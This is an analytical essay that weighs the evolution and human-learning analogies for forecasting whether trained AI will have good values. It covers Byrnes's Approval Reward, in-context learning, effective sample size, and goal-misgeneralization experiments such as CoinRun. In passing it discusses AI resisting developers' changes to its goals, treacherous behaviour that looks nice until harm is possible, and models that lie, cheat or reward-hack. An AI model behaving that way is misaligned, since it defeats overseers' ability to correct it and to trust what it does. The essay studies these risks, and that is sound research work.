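Byrnes worries more about AI than about Ev's humans because he thinks human kindness depends on unusual rewards. He attributes people's decency mostly to inborn drives, as in his objection to the argument from parenting. In his 2025 essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he singles out a drive he calls *Approval Reward*.

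Suppose a man is talking to a woman called Zoe, and they are paying attention to each other. His brain rewards him when Zoe seems pleased and punishes him when she seems upset. He comes to want Zoe to like him and what he is doing. Later, his brain also responds when he merely imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this probably happens thousands of times a day in most people. As a result, they follow social norms, feel proud of doing so even when nobody is watching, and shun people who don't.

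Byrnes thinks most rewards would have a very different effect from Approval Reward. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule, he expects the robot to want people to notice it following rules and to have no objection to deceiving them. The difference is that Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts and plans, so a woman who considers cheating a friend may feel ashamed before she has done anything. Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they lack this kind of access to the learner's thoughts, and says that almost all of those in published reinforcement learning research are behaviorist.

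Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also explains why people don't behave like the agents in pessimists' theories. An agent that wants to cure cancer would try to keep that desire, much as Turner expects an AI that values bananas to go on valuing them. But people often welcome changes in their values. In Byrnes's view, people endorse roughly those desires that would impress their friends and idols, who may well admire an open mind. An AI without Approval Reward would have no similar reason to let developers change its goals.

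The biological part of the theory is speculative. *Social drives 1* divides a "compassion / spite circuit" into four streams of reward, which Byrnes names Sympathy, Approval, Schadenfreude and Provocation. He attributes the circuit to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus. But in the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says the cells he thinks mark someone as a friend or an enemy are, to his knowledge, "not yet known to science". He based his guess about them on hunger, which involves two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one active when people are hungry and the other when they have eaten enough.

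One reader asked how a desire for approval could explain why people punish those who break harmless norms, such as by wearing the wrong clothes. Punishing them could not win anyone approval until people recognized punishment as a sign of disapproval. Byrnes suggested that people first get angry for ordinary reasons. For example, a girl who wants pizza for dinner gets angry with her sister for demanding sushi. Everyone learns that anger at a thing signals dislike of it, and people then show anger to impress others who share the dislike. The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes had not worked out in detail what turns the sister into an enemy.

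Approval could matter greatly even if Byrnes is wrong about the cells. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms began to spread as a result. This claim does not depend on any particular circuit. In the comments on *6 reasons*, Byrnes mostly attributes sociopathy to very weak Approval and Sympathy Reward, so sociopaths may show what happens when these rewards are very weak.

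### Why a reinforcement learner might lack it

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a new kind of reinforcement learner that uses some of the brain's algorithms, not from language models. It would have Approval Reward only if programmers put that into its reward function, and nobody knows how to write the code. Even if somebody worked it out, the AI would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Companies might also leave Approval Reward out if it made them less competitive.

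Byrnes doubts that such an AI could learn kindness just by watching kind people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines seeing a man queue for ice cream. Someone without social drives would learn that people can stand there and get ice cream after a few minutes, but would join the queue only if they already wanted ice cream. Most people would also get a slight sense that they ought to join, because they have an inborn wish to fit in. Byrnes expects an AI without that wish to learn a great deal about what people want and to use that knowledge for its own ends.

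A commenter suggested that children might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, perhaps in the way they learn that objects still exist when out of sight. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks behave as if they know this about objects without having met another animal. He added that even in kind cultures, people think of being mean, and that they choose between kindness and meanness in each interaction based on what they want. The commenter largely conceded the point, but still wondered whether culture could shape social drives early in life.

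Approval Reward might not be enough in an AGI anyway. One reader remarked that people don't seek the approval of birds, because birds are not part of human social life. Byrnes has suggested that people find admiration most rewarding when it comes from those who feel important to them. A vastly more capable AI might not find people important. In the discussion of *6 reasons*, he said he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work on AGI, but no proof that it couldn't.

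### What language models get from human text

Optimists can answer that language models already learn kindness without any such code, first from human writing and then from human feedback. Byrnes accepts much of this. When a model learns to predict that a polite person will write "thank you", it also becomes more likely to write "thank you" itself. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing in the brain resembles it. People imitate others when they want to. A boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, but he is less likely to if he despises the skateboarder.

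Byrnes finds it implausible that current models are only pretending to be nice. Kind behaviour in human writing is seldom the first step of a murderous plan, so a model that imitates it is probably not scheming either.

He illustrates how much imitation matters with some partly made-up numbers. Suppose that a network with random parameters has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. The improvement from predicting text, measured in factors of ten, would then be

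log₁₀(10^−3 ÷ 10^−50) = 47

out of a total of about 49.5. That is 95%, a little below Byrnes's estimate that 99% of a current model's skill comes from imitation, but close enough for his purposes. On either figure, later training mostly selects from behaviour that the model already had.

The selection can still go wrong. Imagine that out of every 100 behaviours a model picks up from text, 60 are reliably nice, 3 are treacherous, meaning nice until there is an opportunity to do harm, and 37 are rude or incoherent. Human feedback can remove the rude and incoherent ones, but the treacherous ones look just like the nice ones. Removing all 37 would leave the ratio of nice to treacherous behaviours at 20 to 1. Training on checkable problems rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to worsen that ratio. He cites reports that models with more of this training lie and cheat more often,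 though experiments on reward hacking provide better evidence on this.

Some people find language models more reassuring than Byrnes does. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes how its author became less pessimistic over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The author still does not want AGI to align itself unsupervised, and proposes more than doubling the growth rate of alignment research. Pessimists answer that the kindness of language models is fake or fragile and will disappear as the models become more powerful. Byrnes writes "Beats me" about who is right, since he thinks AGI will be a different kind of system.

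Byrnes therefore disagrees with the optimists largely about which systems will matter. But if he is right about imitation, the most reassuring fact about language models is a way they differ from people. An optimist can reasonably rely on that fact, but it doesn't support the human learning analogy.

### Learning without changing the parameters

Pope argued that evolution's two-level structure made humans diverge from fitness, and that ordinary AI training lacks this structure. Language models complicate the second claim, because they can learn new tasks from examples in their input. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines this *in-context learning* as learning from such examples without any change to the model's parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the examples to temporary training data. In symbols,

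answer = T(examples, question; θ)

where T is the model and θ its parameters, which stay fixed.

Suppose the input pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and then asks what goes with 4. The model could look for a multiplier w. If it started with w = 0 and measured its error by half the average squared difference, the slope would be −7.5. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 would give

w = 0 − (0.4 × −7.5) = 3

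and the answer 12. According to *Context Collapse*, Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) can imitate gradient descent when trained on problems of this type. A rival explanation is that a model treats the examples as clues to which task it faces and predicts accordingly. *When Context Sticks* (2026) adopts the first view and treats the transformer as a "learned inner-loop optimizer", in order to study what happens when the examples suddenly change.

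On that view, gradient descent has already built something that learns by itself. But the learner in this example only fits a line to numbers. Human brains also came with their own pleasures and pains, which allowed people's goals to diverge from genetic fitness. Long chains of thought are a closer match, because a model can try an approach, write down what happened and build on it for thousands of steps while its parameters stay the same. Its conclusions could in principle include new aims. Developers can penalize bad reasoning afterwards, as one of Pope's defenders pointed out, but only if they can recognize it.

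In 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading example of a model that learns without changing its parameters, Byrnes and Shah argued about this kind of learning. Byrnes doubted that it could continue indefinitely. If developers train a model to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it, then the more biology the model already knows, the less it gains from learning how to learn from the book. Evolution avoided this problem, he argued, because a genome of less than a gigabyte can't hold much of what an adult knows, so the brain had to be a good learner. He also argued that developers would be solving the same hard problem twice, once in the training algorithm and again inside the model.

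Byrnes wanted an AGI to be able to build new ideas on old ones without limit. Shah doubted that people, who count as generally intelligent, can do that, especially without paper. He also suggested that an AI could learn linear algebra by writing in an external memory instead of changing its parameters. Byrnes answered that notes are a poor substitute for knowledge. An experienced bicycle mechanic has learned thousands of connected facts, and the right one comes to mind when a chain feels loose. A mechanic who had to search a huge notebook would get bogged down. Another participant found it odd that an AI might store its English in its parameters and the French it learned later somewhere else. Shah thought such a division was possible, with general skills in the parameters and most facts in the external memory. He also expected developers to keep updating the parameters between periods of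 use.

Models can now work with much longer inputs, as one of Byrnes's critics predicted. This makes Shah's position more plausible than it was in 2021, but it does not show that a model can keep building on new ideas for years.

If an AI changes its parameters during use, the best comparison depends on how it does so. The participant who raised the example of French generally favoured the evolution analogy, but said he would move towards Byrnes's view if developers simply continued ordinary gradient descent with smaller steps. The AI would then resemble a person who goes on learning, and developers would still choose what each update improves. But he thought training would more likely produce a new rule for updating the parameters. That would be much closer to evolution, because an outer process would have built the inner learner, and the inner learner's criterion for improvement might be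 one that no developer chose.

Byrnes has reviewed the debate over the sharp left turn, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he connects it with open-ended learning by AIs acting on their own. He worries that such learning could be dangerous whether or not the update rule came from an evolution-like search. Ev wrote the learning algorithm herself, and her humans still used what they learned to change the drives she had given them.

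## Whether each objection also counts against the favoured analogy

Byrnes's position shows that someone can prefer the human learning analogy to the evolution analogy without being an optimist about alignment. The preference would still be unfair if the reasons for rejecting evolution applied equally to human learning. Pessimists who prefer the evolution analogy would be just as unfair if their objections to human learning applied equally to evolution.

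### Who has made the charge

Each side has accused the other of a double standard, mostly in passing, and neither has developed the charge into a full argument. The clearest version against the optimists is one sentence in Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He wrote that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AIs as a reason to expect good outcomes, "in circumstances where it would be easy to find many similar distinctions". He didn't say which parallels or distinctions.

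Mowshowitz also objected to the standard behind Pope's argument. Pope sets evolution aside because he believes that he knows what caused the sudden growth in human abilities and that this cause is missing from AI development. Mowshowitz thought most arguments from precedent would fail by that standard, and he had not seen Pope or other sceptics propose it more generally.

Matthew Barnett made a similar charge against the other side in *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024). He observed that people who worry about AI are quick to criticize analogies that make it sound harmless, such as a toaster or Google Maps. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, had objected that people designed and coded Google Maps, whereas nobody produces AI systems that way. Barnett agreed that Google Maps was a bad analogy, but doubted that the chimpanzee analogy used by people who worry about AI deserved more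 trust. He wanted them to apply "the same degree of rigor" to the analogies they liked. Another critic complained that pessimists can dismiss any reassuring precedent by imagining a future AI so extreme that the comparison fails, but the worrying comparisons would also fail for an AI that extreme.

Pope answered Mowshowitz in the comments. He said that what anyone can infer from one case to another depends on which causes produced the outcome and whether they play the same role in both cases, not on the degree of similarity between the cases. Brains and AI systems obviously differ, he wrote, but they share causes that work in similar ways. Mowshowitz agreed that they should compare causes rather than count similarities, and concluded that they disagreed about the causes. He still encouraged Pope to consider what the same reasoning would imply for his other comparisons.

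### A test for relevance

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the form of an argument by analogy: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, and so A leads to C. In its example, AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. Such an argument therefore depends on which similarities are relevant.

In *Models and Analogies in Science*, a book from the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between two cases from causal relations within each one. Gas molecules resemble billiard balls because both move and collide. Within the billiard case, a ball's motion causes it to push on whatever it hits, so we can infer that moving molecules push on the walls of their container. Molecules have no colour, unlike billiard balls, but this difference doesn't affect the inference because colour plays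 no part in the push.

Paul Bartha made the requirement stricter in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He asks anyone who uses an analogy to state the connection that produced the result in the known case, and he requires that there be no good reason to think this connection would fail in the new case.

We can test each analogy by identifying the feature that produced the relevant outcome in humans, then asking whether AI training has that feature. Preferring one analogy is justified if AI training has the feature behind that analogy's conclusion but lacks the feature behind the other's. Rejecting one analogy because of a difference that would equally weaken the favoured one is a double standard.

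One of Pope's defenders illustrated the test with elections. Natural selection mostly favours individuals over groups, for reasons that biologists understand. Elections also select, but people vote for parties, which are already groups, so the biological finding is no reason to think that elections can't favour groups.

The same cause can even have different effects in two cases. Pope's example is the rule that a more powerful optimizer, running for longer, makes more progress. In AI development, the rule predicts only that larger training runs will keep producing better systems. In human history, it predicts a sudden leap, because culture increased effective optimization power about a billionfold in a very short time.

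Pope also put his argument in terms of probability. The standard rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × P(result | general tendency) ÷ P(result | no general tendency)

According to Pope, Soares treats humanity's sharp left turn as almost certain if powerful optimization processes generally tend to produce such turns, and almost impossible if they don't. Pope thinks evolution's peculiarities would have produced the turn anyway, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds that the general tendency exists stay the same. A more cautious reader might think the turn was certain with the tendency and 80% likely without it. If that reader had given the tendency a 30% chance, they should then raise it to about 35%.

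The same calculation applies to children. Here the result is that most people grow up reasonably kind, and the tendency is for rewards and good examples to make any capable learner kind. If inborn drives would have made most people kind anyway, both probabilities are again close to 1, and Pope's reason for discounting evolution is an equally good reason for discounting children's kindness as evidence.

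In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says that if people understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and it doesn't apply to AI development, nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. Applied evenly, this rule would also stop people from citing children's kindness if it turned out to come from an inheritance that AIs lack. Pope can reply that nobody has established the mechanism behind children's kindness. But he would then be relying on a result that nobody can yet explain, which is a weaker position than he claims to have about evolution.

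### The objections side by side

| Objection | Effect on the evolution analogy | Effect on the human learning analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-level optimization | Weakens forecasts, but not the point that behaviour can hide motives | Little direct effect |
| Sample size | One evolutionary history | Many people, who share most of their inheritance |
| Unknown reward design | Selection chose rewards without foresight, unlike developers | Strong, since an AI's rewards may be nothing like a child's |
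| Continual learning | Applies to models whose parameters stay fixed in use | Applies to the same models |
| Inherited social drives | Little effect on the claim that goals can diverge | Strong against expecting kindness |
| Parity of power | Little effect | Strong against predictions about an AI nobody can stop |
| "Humans are a special case" | Weakens forecasts | Weakens forecasts |
| "The mechanism differs" | Weakens forecasts | Weakens forecasts, probably by less |
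| "Only one instance" | Weakens forecasts, but not the existence proof | Applies if each species counts as one instance |

### Differences that optimists have to answer

Optimists' best reason for treating the analogies differently is that evolution is a bi-level optimization process. Natural selection affected people's wants only through genes, whereas gradient descent and experience both act on the learner directly. If that indirectness explains why people don't want fitness, then the objection counts against the evolution analogy, because AI training isn't indirect in this way, but not against the human learning analogy.

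People disagree about how large this difference is in practice. In the thread *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, one participant compared five months, roughly the length of the largest training runs, with fifty years of human life. The human period is about a hundred times longer, but the participant guessed that AIs would still do more thinking in theirs because they read and think so much faster. Another objected that fitness depends on very distant consequences, and that familiar failures such as birth control took between 10,000 and 300,000 years to appear. Comparing five months with fifty years also leaves out how often correction happens, since gradient descent updates a network a great many times in five months, while natural selection doesn't update a brain at all in fifty years.

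More frequent correction doesn't remove every worry that people illustrate with evolution, because a reward that depends only on behaviour is the same whichever motive produced the behaviour. Optimists need another reason to expect the intended motive, such as a bias towards simple solutions.

The human learning analogy leaves out how the rewards are chosen. A child's rewards come from brain circuitry that natural selection adjusted over millions of years. An AI's rewards come from developers, who have to guess which ones will produce the values they want. Byrnes accounts for this choice by giving programmers the role of evolution. Pope objects to this comparison. He told Mowshowitz that people often try to "rescue" the evolution analogy this way, and that programmers' reasons for choosing a training method have very little in common with how evolution "chose" one.

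Pope is right that programmers can plan ahead and evolution couldn't. But nobody designed children's reward circuitry, so human learning provides no examples of people choosing rewards well. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that a taste for ice cream is easy to explain in reinforcement learning terms after the fact. Developers have to predict that kind of surprise before they train the system, and any evidence that they can will have to come from their record with AI systems.

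Inherited social drives are a bigger problem for optimists, because the conclusion that rewards make people kind may depend on them. The drives matter much less to the claim that rewards make people care about something related to their rewards. The dog-lover would be good evidence for this second claim even if her rewards were unique to humans. Optimists can cite her as evidence that training shapes values in an intelligible way, but they need another argument to show that those values will be good.

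Equality of power among people limits the conclusion in a similar way. People's behaviour among equals may still be a good guide to how rewards form values, but it is a poor guide to how a learner will behave once nobody can punish it. Mowshowitz drew a pessimistic lesson from the same kind of evidence, arguing that individuals, and not just the species, regularly behave in new ways when they gain a new ability and know they can use it, in situations far removed from those they learned in. He called these local sharp left turns. That stretches the term, but anyone who accepts human lives as evidence has to count these cases too.

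Continual learning affects both analogies. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes describes someone working on a hard science question for ten minutes. What they learn in the first five minutes permanently changes their brain, and they need those changes to make progress in the next five. The language models he was discussing keep the same parameters while they work. In this respect they differ both from brains and from the humans in the evolution analogy, who kept learning for tens of thousands of years with almost no correction from natural selection.

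If future AIs learn continually, both analogies will fit them better, but this would give optimists little reassurance. The human learning analogy would then imply that an AI's values keep changing with experience, as a person's do between the ages of 15 and 40. To predict those changes, developers would need to know what the AI was going to experience. Byrnes thinks evidence from language models would be worthless for such a system, and he compares relying on it to studying one algorithm to learn the properties of an unrelated one. That seems too strong if the new system also learns from human writing and feedback, but his warning is fair for systems that don't.

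Despite these objections, optimists can justifiably prefer human learning to evolution as evidence about how a given set of rewards shapes a learner's values. But they would be applying a double standard if they also used human learning to predict that an AI will be kind, while rejecting pessimists' use of evolution because its mechanism is special.

### How many cases billions of people provide

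Pope's argument about sample size is that humanity evolved once but contains billions of learners. How much this helps depends on how similar those learners are. Suppose n people each provide one observation with variance σ², and any two observations have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m *independent* observations would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. If we set the two variances equal, we get the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

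m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and then hardly changes:

| People observed | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between people is 0.1, even a very large number of them provides only about as much evidence as ten independent cases. The first hundred people provide most of that evidence.

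Nobody has measured ρ for minds in general. In a simple model, each learner's values depend partly on what kind of learner it is and partly on its individual circumstances. Then

ρ = variance between kinds ÷ (variance between kinds + variance within a kind)

If AIs could differ from people much more than people differ from one another, ρ would be close to 1, and everyone who has ever lived would count as little more than one case. A ρ of 0.1 would mean that nine-tenths of the variation among possible learners exists among humans, which seems generous to the optimists.

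Large numbers are much more useful for comparing people with one another. Suppose researchers compare k people who grew up with dogs with k otherwise similar people who didn't. Whatever all of them have in common cancels out, and the variance of the difference between the two averages is

2σ² × (1 − ρ) ÷ k

Comparing billions of people who did and didn't grow up with a dog could show very precisely how doing so affects human values, because the error shrinks as the number of people, k, grows. But the comparison can't show whether a learner without human reward circuitry would be affected in the same way, because everyone in both groups has that circuitry.

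Even so, ten cases would be better than one. Pope's third reason, that human learning samples a wider range of learning processes than human evolution does, also holds, because people vary in their genes and upbringing. But the numbers are no reason to be billions of times more confident in human learning than in evolution.

### Differences that pessimists have to answer

Yudkowsky and Soares discount childhood as an analogy for AI because an infant inherits machinery that an AI lacks. This is a good reason not to infer from kind children that AIs will be kind, since that machinery may be what makes children kind. But the evolution analogy also relies on humans, so a pessimist who raises this objection has to consider whether humans diverge from fitness because of special causes too. The best evidence for the evolution analogy is that people use contraception, and that may be because early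 humans had no concept of fitness and culture then changed their surroundings far faster than natural selection could respond.

Natural selection also produced the inherited machinery. It favoured genes that left more descendants, regardless of anyone's welfare, yet it produced people who look after strangers. If pessimists treat evolution as the precedent for AI training, they should count sympathy among its results as well as contraception. They can say that sympathy arose from unusual conditions, such as life in small groups of relatives, and that an arbitrary set of goals is unlikely to include it. That may be true, but it requires a view about which parts of human evolution were unusual, and optimists want to make the same kind of distinction.

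The existence proof avoids these difficulties because it needs only one case, however peculiar. The objection that humans evolved only once counts much more against a forecast, because we can learn little from one case about how often something happens.

The evolution analogy depends on a single case as heavily as the human learning analogy depends on a single species, because only humans became able to understand genetic fitness and then declined to pursue it. A pessimist could also count other species, since no squirrel wants to maximize its genetic fitness, but this adds little evidence. Squirrels couldn't have formed the idea, and all animals share ancestors and the same process of selection, so adding species is like adding people to a sample with a high ρ.

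The objection that the mechanism differs is also risky for pessimists, who use it to argue that a network trained to predict text will be alien inside, even if it talks like a person. Brains do differ from networks in ways that could affect goals. Byrnes points out that a brain has separate machinery for what it expects and what it wants, whereas a language model trained only to predict text has no obvious distinction between expecting the next word and wanting it. But natural selection has no machinery for wanting at all, and it acts on genes. Anyone who rejects the childhood analogy just because the mechanism differs would have to reject the evolution analogy too.

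The strongest reply is that evolution resembles gradient descent more closely than it first appears. For a trait that depends on many genes, a standard equation in genetics says that

change in average trait ≈ genetic variance × slope of log average fitness

Like natural selection, gradient descent moves in proportion to a slope, with the step size in place of the genetic variance. In one online debate, a participant argued that mutation and selection become equivalent to gradient descent when the steps are small. Another thought the equivalence depended on too many simplifications to mean much. Participants also disagreed about whether brains follow gradients at all, so it isn't obvious that brains are closer to gradient descent than evolution is on this point.

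The similarity still isn't enough to forecast goals. The genetic equation uses slopes for traits that genes influence, while gradient descent follows slopes for the network's own parameters. A sceptic in the debate added that the two processes tend to find different solutions. A mutation might lead a brain to carry out ten million steps of thought in a row, as long as this didn't use much energy. Gradient descent, in the networks people were using, favoured shallow computations with few steps in sequence. The sceptic therefore thought it was a mistake to expect hidden planners inside networks just because evolution had produced planning animals.

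The same sceptic proposed judging each analogy by its predictions, and asked whether evolution had helped anyone predict anything about neural networks apart from disaster. A defender offered several parallels. Species that adapt to a narrow habitat do badly elsewhere, much as networks can do badly outside their training data. Species that move to a new environment often lose structures they no longer use, as networks trained on a new task can lose old skills. The sceptic answered that such parallels are easy to find after the fact, whereas brains had inspired successful designs, including networks that process images and systems that learn by replaying stored experiences.

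This record favours brains as a guide to what networks can do, but it is much less clear that it favours them as a guide to what values networks will have. Pope's own examples in his reply to Mowshowitz aren't about values either. He sensibly inferred from brains that some learning rules other than gradient descent can compete with it, and that some designs need far less data than GPT-4 did.

Some supposed differences between people and networks also look smaller on closer inspection. A commenter under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* cited the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". The commenter took this as proof that models don't learn facts as people do. Others replied that people have similar trouble. Someone who practises recalling a definition from a word may struggle to recall the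 word from its definition, and one participant guessed that only about 20% of what he had learned about Greek letters carried over to the opposite direction. Models can also reverse a fact easily when it is in their prompt. The exchange didn't show that people and models learn alike, but it showed how easy it is to compare a model's weakness with an idealized human.

Pessimists can therefore justifiably keep evolution as an existence proof while rejecting childhood as a reason to expect kind AIs, because the existence proof doesn't require the mechanisms to match those of AI training and the prediction of kindness probably does. The same reasoning doesn't justify using evolution to predict bad goals while excluding human learning as too different from AI training. That would require an independent argument about how gradient descent selects goals.

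### The choice of benchmark

A precedent is a success or a failure only by some benchmark, and the two sides often use different benchmarks for the two analogies:

| Precedent | Benchmark that makes it look successful | Benchmark that makes it look like a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The number of living humans | Wanting genetic fitness for its own sake |
| Human learning | Accepting the norms of one's society | Maximizing the activity of one's own reward circuitry |

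Upbringing seems to succeed at alignment where evolution fails partly because upbringing is judged generously and evolution strictly. Belrose and Pope use a generous benchmark for upbringing, though Pope openly says that people are misaligned with their own reward. Cannell applies the generous benchmark to evolution instead in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*.

We can remove that part by asking the same questions about both cases. In both, the learner mostly doesn't want the training signal itself, since few people aim for genetic fitness and few would give up their families for more activity in their reward circuitry. But what the learner wants is usually recognizably related to the signal. People want food, sex and the safety of their children, all obviously connected to fitness, and they love the dogs that gave them pleasure. The two cases then differ only in their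 degree of success, and this difference is much smaller than the one in the usual debate.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that selection optimized dogs for good behaviour in the environments where they lived, so genetic fitness is the wrong standard for judging them. It says the claim that reinforcement learning optimizes AIs to maximize reward at all costs involves the same mistake, because in practice AIs learn behaviour that suits the situations they trained in.

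That seems right as a description of what training selects. But it sets a very easy standard for success, since selecting for a behaviour in certain situations will usually produce roughly that behaviour in those situations. A man who buys a well-behaved puppy from a quiet farm wants to know how it will behave around his children. Developers likewise want to know what an AI will do in situations that differ from its training, and good behaviour during training isn't enough to tell them.

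A fairer benchmark is whether an AI keeps doing what its developers intended when its situation changes, since that is what they want and reward is only a means to it. Natural selection has no intentions, so it can fail by this benchmark only in the loose sense in which people speak of its "goal". A child's reward circuitry has no intentions either. Parents do, so a parent's success is the closest human match to a developer's.

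Upbringing has a mixed record by this benchmark. Many people stay honest after they leave home, but many behave worse when they can get away with it. The objection about inherited drives is also strongest when the human learning analogy relies on upbringing. Optimists can avoid that objection by basing the analogy on the brain's reward circuitry instead, but then they can no longer count obedience to parents' wishes as the success they are trying to explain.

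### How much the preference changes a forecast

A person might treat the two analogies unfairly and still make much the same forecast, if other evidence dominates. An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose that evolution suggests a 0.9 chance that a powerful AI will have badly divergent values, human learning suggests 0.2, and all other evidence suggests 0.5. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average:

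forecast = (weight of human learning × 0.2) + (weight of evolution × 0.9) + (weight of other evidence × 0.5)

With Pope's original weights, this gives

(0.60 × 0.2) + (0.04 × 0.9) + (0.36 × 0.5) = 0.336

or about 0.34. If someone swaps the weights of human learning and evolution, the forecast rises to about 0.73. These people might agree about everything else, including what each analogy suggests on its own, and one would still think disaster more than twice as likely as the other.

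Now suppose they give 89% of the weight to other evidence. An optimist gives 10% to human learning and 1% to evolution, and a pessimist does the opposite:

| Weights (human learning / evolution / other) | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 60 / 4 / 36 | 0.34 |
| 4 / 60 / 36 | 0.73 |
| 10 / 1 / 89 | 0.47 |
| 1 / 10 / 89 | 0.54 |

The optimist and the pessimist each still favour one analogy by ten to one, but their forecasts now differ by only about six percentage points. The gap is always the difference between what the analogies suggest (0.7) multiplied by the weight that the swap moves. The swap moves 56 percentage points of weight in Pope's case and nine in the other case.

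The average hides one important distinction. Giving evolution a weight of 4% treats it as a weak reason to expect divergent values. Pope's later view was that it is no reason at all, which would mean removing it and sharing its weight among the remaining evidence:

(0.12 + 0.18) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.31

If inherited drives also disqualified the analogy with human childhood, the forecast would rise to 0.5, the figure that the other evidence suggested. An optimist therefore gains far more from keeping the childhood analogy than from rejecting the evolution analogy. With Pope's weights, removing evolution lowers the forecast by only about two percentage points, but removing childhood as well raises it by about 19.

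## What experiments on trained AI systems add

The choice between the two analogies hardly affects a forecast that rests mostly on other evidence. Much of that evidence now comes from experiments on trained networks. Pope himself gave more weight to such results, and some people would go further and stop using either analogy.

### The case for dropping both analogies

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using evolution to forecast AI to estimating an ongoing war's casualties from figures for past wars. Researchers can now train a network by any method they choose and see how it behaves in unfamiliar conditions. The essay argues that this evidence, even if poor, is much better than a comparison with evolution.

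The essayist admits that an analogy with animals was misleading. Because intelligence and goals go together in animals, the essayist expected in 2015 that any AI that behaved intelligently would have goals people could easily observe. Language models later held intelligent conversations without pursuing much of anything. A friend who read a draft asked for a better analogy, but the essayist had none. Likewise, nothing in daily life resembles moving through space, so a beginner in rocketry just has to learn how it works.

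In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett complained that people offer analogies as illustrations and then treat them as arguments. Listeners assume the comparison is based on a worked-out model of AI, when often there is none. He wanted people to use fewer analogies rather than look for better ones. One reader suggested a compromise in which people could use analogies, but only as weak evidence that a proper model or statistics about similar cases should override.

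This argument also counts against the human learning analogy. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* thought human reward circuitry was a better comparison than evolution, since brains and language models both start as partly random networks and learn by prediction and reinforcement. The commenter still ranked the comparison with human reward circuitry below experiments on language models.

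Yudkowsky and Byrnes would both reply that today's systems may not represent the later ones that matter. That is a good reason to be cautious about the experiments, but it doesn't support the analogies, because a hunter-gatherer or a child is also very different from a future AI.

Experiments can also test the analogies. Someone who reasons from evolution should expect training to produce goals that were only correlated with reward during training and that diverge from it in new conditions. Someone who reasons from human learning should expect goals that are recognizably related to what training rewarded, and that depend on what the learner was thinking when the reward arrived. Neither should expect a learner to pursue reward for its own sake, since few people pursue genetic fitness or the activity of their own reward circuitry. An experiment helps us choose between the analogies only if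 they lead to different predictions.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

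An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere.

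Someone reasoning from evolution would have expected this result, and Langosco and colleagues themselves point out that people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. But the result is just as unsurprising to someone reasoning from human learning. A boy who always gets sweets at his grandmother's house may come to love going there, whether or not there are sweets. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either analogy.

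CoinRun weakens one of Pope's explanations. He argued that early humans couldn't come to value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. But the CoinRun agent could see the coin in every level and still learned to run to the right, so a learner can miss the intended goal even when it can detect that goal. This happened because reaching the coin and running to the right earned exactly the same reward, which can happen in any kind of training.

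Optimists can answer that developers, unlike natural selection, can fix the problem by varying the training data. That works if they know what to vary. In another of the experiments, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem about 89% of the time. Its training had never required it to choose between colour and shape, and the researchers could not have predicted which it would favour from evolution or human childhood.

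In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. People who reason from human learning can compare the agent to a miser, who values money even after it has stopped being useful to him. But these agents were small networks trained only on their games, so their behavior is weak evidence about systems trained on much of what people have written.

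### Insecure code and bad character

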